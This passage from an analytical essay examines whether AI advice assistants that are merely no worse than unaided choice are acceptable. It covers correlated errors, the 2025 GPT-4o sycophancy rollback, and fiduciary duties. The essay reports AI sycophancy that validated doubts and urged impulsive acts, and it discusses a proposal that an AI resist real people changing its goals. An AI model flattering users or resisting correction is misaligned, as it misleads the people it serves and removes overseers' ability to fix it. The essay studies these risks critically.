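Raghavan has since written a partial defence of monoculture with the philosopher Brian Hedden. They respond to the common objection that a shared algorithm would shut the same unlucky people out of every job. If the number of jobs is fixed, they argue, the same number of people will be out of work however firms choose, and someone the first firm passes over may be the next firm's top remaining candidate. They take more seriously the objection that many different algorithms hold more information than one, but note that a developer could combine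 them into a single algorithm that does at least as well, if this is feasible in practice. The Colombian law test suggests that this remedy is limited, because combining models gains little when they make the same mistakes.

Their answer about jobs does not apply to personal advice. A fixed number of vacancies limits how many people can be left without work, but nothing similar limits how many can choose a life that makes them lonely. If an assistant misleads a million people about their need for friends, their loss is not offset by gains for other people.

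### Were people's mistakes ever independent?

A defender of the baseline argument can reply that people have always made mistakes together. They read the same newspapers, trust the same experts and grow up with the same ideas about success. A whole generation can believe, without AI, that a prestigious job will make them happy. The participants in Music Lab also followed the crowd, though less than the agents did.

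Spiro found some support for this. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters already tended to err in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The models probably learnt common mistakes from human writing, though the correlation rests on only five subject areas. Spiro found no sign that forecasters moved towards the models' predictions after ChatGPT's release by more than the facts would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and the forecasters were unusually skilled, so they may have been less inclined than most people to defer to a chatbot.

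To judge the added risk, we therefore need to compare the correlation with assistants to the correlation without them. If culture and the media already produce a correlation of 0.01 and assistants raise it to 0.02, the standard deviation in the example rises from 9,950 to about 14,100. If assistants instead tailor their advice to each person and lower the correlation to 0.005, the standard deviation falls from 9,950 to about 7,000. Either could happen. An assistant that asks about a person's circumstances might produce more varied choices than a bestselling career guide does.

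But people can share many mistakes with those around them without producing a large spread. Suppose the million people live in families of four, and relatives influence one another enough that their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while different families err independently. The standard deviation is then only about 157. The job-seeker's brother may give the same bad advice to everyone he knows, but he knows few people, and other brothers give other advice. A weak influence on everybody widens the spread far more than a strong influence within small groups. To match the assistants' effect, the defender has to point to an older influence, such as television, that also reaches nearly everyone and that assistants partly displace.

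The same reach also spreads good advice. Suppose an assistant halves each person's chance of a bad choice, from 1% to 0.5%, but introduces a correlation of 0.01 where there was none. The expected number of bad choices falls to 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 7,050. Even if harm grows with the square of the number of bad choices, expected harm is about a quarter lower than with independent errors at 1%. Under that assumption, the assistant would do more harm than good only if the correlation rose above about 0.015. Good enough advice can therefore outweigh the harm from correlation. The baseline argument, however, requires only that the assistant be as good as unaided choice, and an assistant that merely met that standard would widen the spread of outcomes without reducing the expected number of bad choices.

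### The week ChatGPT flattered everyone

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

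Several changes to the model's training caused the flattery, though each had looked beneficial by itself. One gave weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reaction.

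The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Critics of the baseline argument can cite this episode as evidence. Within two days, one company's decision changed the advice that hundreds of millions of people received, all in the same direction. Advice from friends does not get worse for everyone at once. Users in the trial had also approved of the update, so asking individuals whether they were satisfied did not reveal the fault. OpenAI itself pointed to "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

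Defenders can point out that the flattering version was in use for only about five days. If the fault in the earlier example had also lasted five days, and its harm had built up evenly, it would have led about 1,400 extra people to choose badly instead of 100,000, and the year's total would have been 10,400 instead of 109,000. Nobody can remove a mistaken belief about prestige from a whole culture that quickly. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about hiring, where discrimination may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes every decision than when the discrimination results from dozens of algorithms interacting.

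A quick repair still does not help someone who resigned on the Saturday, and it depends on somebody noticing the fault. OpenAI's staff could easily see this one in the early reports and users' reactions. The milder tendency to take the user's side, which Cheng and colleagues found in all 11 models they tested, is harder to spot, and people could not have avoided it by switching to a competitor. An assistant that gives slightly too much weight to salary might be even harder to detect, because its users would be content for months and then blame themselves or the city rather than the assistant.

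Because so many people use their assistants, developers can find such faults in a way that friends and relatives cannot. The job-seeker's brother will see too few people change jobs in his lifetime to notice a pattern in his advice. A developer could ask 10,000 willing users, two years after they consulted its assistant about a job, whether they were glad of their choice, and compare the answers across model versions. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback.

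## Is being no worse than unaided choice good enough?

A developer that can find faults in its assistant's advice can also correct them, so it has some control over how good the advice is. Suppose it stops improving the assistant once people do no worse with it than without it. Of 100 job-seekers, 40 would take the wrong job on their own, and 40 do so after consulting the assistant. The assistant adds no risk, but 40 people are still living in the wrong city. If one more question about their friends would have changed ten of those decisions, they could reasonably ask why the developer left it out.

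### Where human judgment may fail

Dai argued in 2018 that AI designers have an obligation not to worsen people's errors of judgment and an opportunity to reduce them. An assistant that merely matched unaided choice would waste that opportunity, even though it met the obligation.

Dai reached this view by comparing people with machine learning programs, which learn from examples. These programs often fail in situations unlike their examples, a problem called distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has chosen or altered to make the program fail. Dai saw no reason why human values wouldn't have similar weaknesses. He had previously thought of human error as something like a software bug that appears in rare cases. The comparison led him to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define set of situations, and often badly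 outside it.

An intent-aligned assistant could take people out of that region while sincerely trying to help. Dai suggested, for example, that AI might offer people stronger versions of social media addiction. Even a diligent search for what a user would like most could in effect become a search for adversarial examples. Suppose that one job in 1,000 would strike a job-seeker as irresistible but make her miserable. If she reads five adverts herself, the chance that such a job is among them is about 0.5%. If the assistant searches 1,000 adverts for the one she would like best, the chance is 63%. The search also finds good jobs that she would have missed, but the bad one would top the list because it appeals to her more. Her misjudgment is therefore more likely to harm her, even though she judges each advert as well as before.

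One commenter replied to Dai that reflection is the dangerous part and instinct is the safety check, since a person may feel that a killing is wrong even when her grand theory of society supports it. Dai answered that gut instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures evolve by accident, and doubted that instinct could tell the player whether it was all right to switch the game off after saving it. Shah thought the analogy with machines was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want.

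People have chosen between pay and friends for generations, so the job-seeker's choice is probably not far outside the range where human judgment works. The analogy is more convincing for choices without precedent. It also has some force for familiar choices when a program has picked the options to appeal to one particular person.

### Two roles for people, and a lost opportunity

Christiano accepted that people behave badly in some situations, but he thought the remedy depended on whether they were training the AI or using it. In iterated amplification, people first help to train the AI. Developers can teach them to make fewer mistakes and arrange their work so that the remaining mistakes do little damage, which Christiano considered necessary for intent alignment. Afterwards the AI serves users, and nobody can replace a user with a highly trained supervisor. For example, an engineer with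 excellent judgment about careers can improve the assistant, but the job-seeker still chooses the city and has to live there.

To help users, Christiano suggested research on how to deliberate well and on which pressures corrupt people's values. He thought progress on AIs that help people clarify what they want "could be a huge win." Designers of potentially manipulative technology could also choose defaults that protect people who have no clear view of how their preferences might change. In the long run he expected AI to do most of this work, but AIs that were better at manipulating users than at helping them could do a lot of damage first. So Christiano thought people should hope for more than parity with unaided choice.

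His argument about lost opportunities explains why. In the comments under Armstrong's post, he guessed that AI and past social change would both improve people's values on average, if one ignored the better changes they prevented. Suppose that the job-seeker's present values lead to a life worth 60 units, judged by the values she would most endorse. Ordinary drift would raise this to 70, and careful reflection to 90. If drift improves her life by 10 units but leaves her with no wish to reflect, she misses the further 20 units that reflection would have added. An assistant that causes exactly as much drift as ordinary life adds no risk, but she still misses those 20 units.

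Christiano nevertheless ranked this work well below getting AI to try to do what people want. He guessed that the same effort spent on improving how society's values change would achieve perhaps a tenth as much. Dai thought that well-motivated AI corrupting human values was about as great a danger as badly motivated AI, and he put both risks above 20% if superhuman AI arrived fairly soon. He also pointed out that about 20 people were then working full-time on AI's motives and, as far as he knew, nobody was working on this problem, so even by Christiano's estimate, assigning two people to it seemed justified. Christiano said that ratio seemed roughly right.

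Christiano and Dai also drew different lessons from people's indifference to how their values change. Christiano thought that, with aligned AI, those who cared about value drift already had a fairly good idea of how to avoid it. In the extreme case, a person could reflect in isolation and take control of her resources only when she was ready. He saw most people's indifference as the larger obstacle. Dai replied that this indifference gives designers more influence over the changes, and that persuading a few designers is easier than persuading all their users. Christiano agreed that such influence could be worth seeking, but warned that in some cases one side's gain is another's loss. An assistant will influence people who have no view about how it should, so its developer has to choose the defaults for them.

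### Shah's doubts

Shah agreed that Dai had found real and neglected problems, but he doubted that AI could solve them without relying on people. Thinkers have tried for thousands of years to work out what is good and have reached little consensus, so he thought it would be very hard to build a system that did better than all of them and was completely correct. Dai answered that he had written about addressing the problem, which does not require solving it completely, and that all human thought so far is a tiny fraction of the computation that is possible.

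Dai's proposals included an AI that ultimately answers to idealised people, such as simulated humans living in a safe and supportive environment. It would use what it learned from real people only as evidence of what the idealised people would conclude. Shah at first preferred to trust people with direct experience. He cited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was acceptable until he underwent it. Christiano and Dai pointed out that idealised people could choose to have such experiences once they were ready, and Shah withdrew the objection.

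The proposal has another drawback. Dai said that such an AI should resist attempts by real people to change its ultimate goal, in case those people had been corrupted. That would protect the job-seeker from some of her own errors, but it would abandon the premise that she can correct the assistant. It would also leave her with little defence if the AI was wrong about what a wiser version of her would want.

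The discussion continued under Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), where Shah favoured social measures. He saw deliberate attempts to corrupt people's values as a problem of incentives, which policy might change. For accidental corruption, he relied on careful overseers who would make their concern clear to the AI. Users would control the assistants they bought and could hurt themselves, but he hoped governance would stop them from significantly harming others. Shah's arrangement might protect society well without helping the job-seeker.

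Dai doubted that keeping risky choices from users would be stable, because competing companies have to satisfy their users' demands, including reckless ones. If a few companies agreed to withhold those choices, somebody else might reinvent the technology, and the companies would hold power that could corrupt them too. Shah agreed that the risk of corruption was a problem.

He was less sure than before that AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophical understanding. He suggested that people are only just capable of philosophical progress, so AI might have more room to improve on them there, although he called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. If he is right, ordinary progress in AI could produce assistants that do better than unaided choice even on questions of value. Dai thought AI would probably help little with such questions unless people first made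 progress on how to do philosophy. Dai has since called philosophical difficulty an additional reason to pause or stop AI development, which is far more demanding than changing how assistants give advice.

### What an adviser owes

Professional advisers are already expected to do better than their clients would alone. A doctor who misses an obvious tumour, for example, cannot excuse it by saying that the patient would have missed it too. Suppose the job-seeker takes the wrong job after drawing up her own table, and another woman takes it because a paid careers adviser never asked about her friends. Both lose 10 units. The second woman has a complaint that the first lacks, even if she would have chosen wrongly by herself, because she confided in the adviser, relied on the adviser's competence and may have stopped looking for help elsewhere.

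A fiduciary, such as a trustee, is someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies the fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour to AI developers. Loyalty forbids a fiduciary to put her own or a third party's interests above those of the person she serves. Care requires her to use competent, informed judgment and to make the effort to acquire the necessary knowledge. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) similarly discusses designing conversational agents as digital fiduciaries.

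Intent alignment resembles loyalty, because an intent-aligned assistant aims at what its user wants and not at somebody else's advantage. But a loyal adviser can still be careless. Advisers also have a separate duty of care, and a competent careers adviser would have asked what the job-seeker stood to lose by moving. Candour would require the assistant to tell her that its tax figure is reliable but its remark about her friends is a guess. That would partly solve the problem Christiano saw in an AI that is better at some kinds of thinking than at others.

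The developer also keeps powers that its users lack. Dai pointed out to Christiano that Google would not let a customer modify its AI or shut it down, and suggested describing such a system as "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies." The job-seeker can reject advice but cannot correct the tendency that produced it, so it seems fair to expect the developer to look for faults that she could not find or fix.

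The comparison with unaided choice still matters for compensation. A client who sues a careless adviser must usually show that the carelessness left her worse off, so the adviser might avoid paying, despite having been careless, by proving that she would have made the same mistake anyway.

One reply is that an assistant is more like a careers guide or a talkative brother than a professional, and nobody holds those to a fiduciary's standard. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* partly allows for this. It applies the same duties to every system but asks for more care and candour from a companion than from a productivity tool. But many assistants are both. The job-seeker may ask for a shorter cover letter and, ten minutes later, whether she would be happy so far from her friends. A developer cannot know in advance which kind of product she will be using, so the assistant would have to become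 more careful when the conversation changes.

A high standard can also deny people help that would improve their lives. Suppose that a quick assistant reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 20% to 15%. A more careful version conducts a long interview and reduces it to 10%, but a share *s* of users lose patience and decide alone. The average chance of a wrong choice is then

10% × (1 − *s*) + 20% × *s*

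which equals 15% when *s* is one half. The careful version does more good overall unless more than half the users give up. But everyone who gives up would have been better off with the quick version, and they may include the people with the least time. If the law required the interview and the developer withdrew the product instead, all the users would be back at 20%. Those who could pay a careers adviser would lose little, and those who could not would lose the most.

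Whether an assistant should have to do better than unaided choice depends partly on how much time and money the extra care takes. Asking a user one more question about their friends takes little of either, so a developer has little excuse for leaving it out. The case for a standard is much weaker when meeting it would make the assistant too slow or too expensive for people who have no other adviser.

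### Questions before advice

Questions that help users find out what they want would support the baseline argument's premise about the assistant's aim. The financial simulations of 2026 provide some evidence that such questions help, since GPT-5.2 gave better advice when a structured message supplied the relevant facts. In the career trial, however, an AI that kept pressing people seems to have left them slightly more doubtful than a plain form did. A short, fixed list of questions may therefore work better than an assistant that keeps probing.

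An assistant can also learn from what people do instead of what they say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose similar lotteries for them. They also decided whether they would rather give the agent their choices or their instructions. This lets people decide how they want to be helped, as the premise requires. But self-ignorance can distort both kinds of information. An agent may pick up the job-seeker's bad habits from her choices, or her mistaken beliefs about herself from her instructions.

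Every question also draws attention to something, so a developer that chooses the questions has some influence over the answers. One safeguard is to have users write down a provisional choice before they see any advice. Maier and colleagues had people do this before discussing their charitable donations, but everyone with an adviser did it, so the experiment cannot show whether it helped. The job-seeker would at least have a record of what she thought before the assistant spoke to her.

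### Delay before irreversible steps

A pause before an irreversible step gives users a chance to correct the assistant, as the argument assumes they can. Shah's proposal to widen AI's tasks gradually would do something similar for society as a whole. The evidence for individual users is indirect and comes from programmers, who were much more willing to reject an agent's whole plan than a single action. This suggests pausing for review of the whole plan. Pausing at every small step could do more harm than good, because repeated approvals seem to make people less careful. But the job-seeker may need a week before she begins to doubt her plan, whereas programmers can often see a fault as soon as they look.

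Waiting also has a downside. Suppose a week's pause leads 6 of the 40 people heading for the wrong job to change their minds, and 2 of the other 60 to abandon the right one. That is a net gain of four good decisions, or 40 units of well-being. If five others have to take the wrong job because the employer offering the right one would not wait, they lose 50 units in total, and the pause does more harm than good.

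A compulsory delay is paternalistic towards an adult who has already thought the matter over. It is less so if she sets it herself, for example by telling the assistant never to send a resignation letter on the day she writes it. But she may later be furious with her manager and order the assistant to send one at once. If it obeys, the delay fails when she needs it. If it refuses, it is resisting correction by the person it serves. As a compromise, the assistant could remind her of the rule and let her cancel it with an extra step, which would at least give her a moment to think.

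### Varied answers

Giving different users different advice would make them less likely to make the same mistakes. The baseline argument's three premises do not mention other users, so this measure mainly supports extending the argument from one person to millions. Varied advice can also help a user question her assistant, if she sees a serious alternative to its first recommendation. In the driving game, agents spread out better when the researchers warned only some of them about congestion. Varying the errors in advice is harder, because different models often make the same ones.

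A developer could vary the recommendation, the reasons for it, or both. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and used eight dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. They generated four replies to each dilemma, pairing each decision with each value. In the job-seeker's case, one reply might recommend staying for the sake of friendship, while another might recommend staying because a contented person gets further in her career. Such an experiment can help show whether people rely on advice because they like the decision or because they share the values behind it. If they mostly follow the decision, offering more varied reasons will do little to make their choices differ.

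Varying the advice across users can conflict with loyalty to each of them. Suppose one way of giving advice leads 15% of users to a wrong choice and another leads 17%. If each is given to half the users, the average is 16%, so one more person in every 100 chooses badly than if everyone got the better advice, for the sake of a more varied population. An adviser should not expose a client to that added risk without telling her. When the evidence favours neither answer, the conflict disappears, and the assistant can show the user both and explain where they differ. She then makes the choice herself, though someone with no view of her own may find two good arguments harder to use than one.

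### Monitoring across users

No user can see how the same advice affected everyone else. Monitoring would support the premise about the assistant's aim, because it shows the developer where the assistant regularly misjudges what users need. The developer could also use it to test the baseline argument's conclusion directly. Users' approval of the flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 showed that immediate ratings are a poor measure of how advice affects people.

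Later outcomes would be more informative, but measuring them takes many people. A developer would need about 5,300 answers for each version of its assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 15% and 17% wrong choices at the usual level of statistical significance. For the same precision among the 30% of users with no idea how they want to be helped, it would need to question about 17,500 users of each version. Comparing versions would not show whether either is better than unaided choice. To learn that, the developer would have to follow a group without the assistant, perhaps by offering a new advice feature to a random half of volunteers.

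Someone must also decide what counts as a bad outcome. If a company decides that lonely people chose wrongly, it may start to steer hundreds of millions of users towards its own idea of a good life. Asking people whether they are glad of their choice lets them judge for themselves, but it cannot reveal value drift without a record of what each person wanted before asking for advice. If the company kept such records on millions of people, they would also be useful to anyone hoping to manipulate those people.
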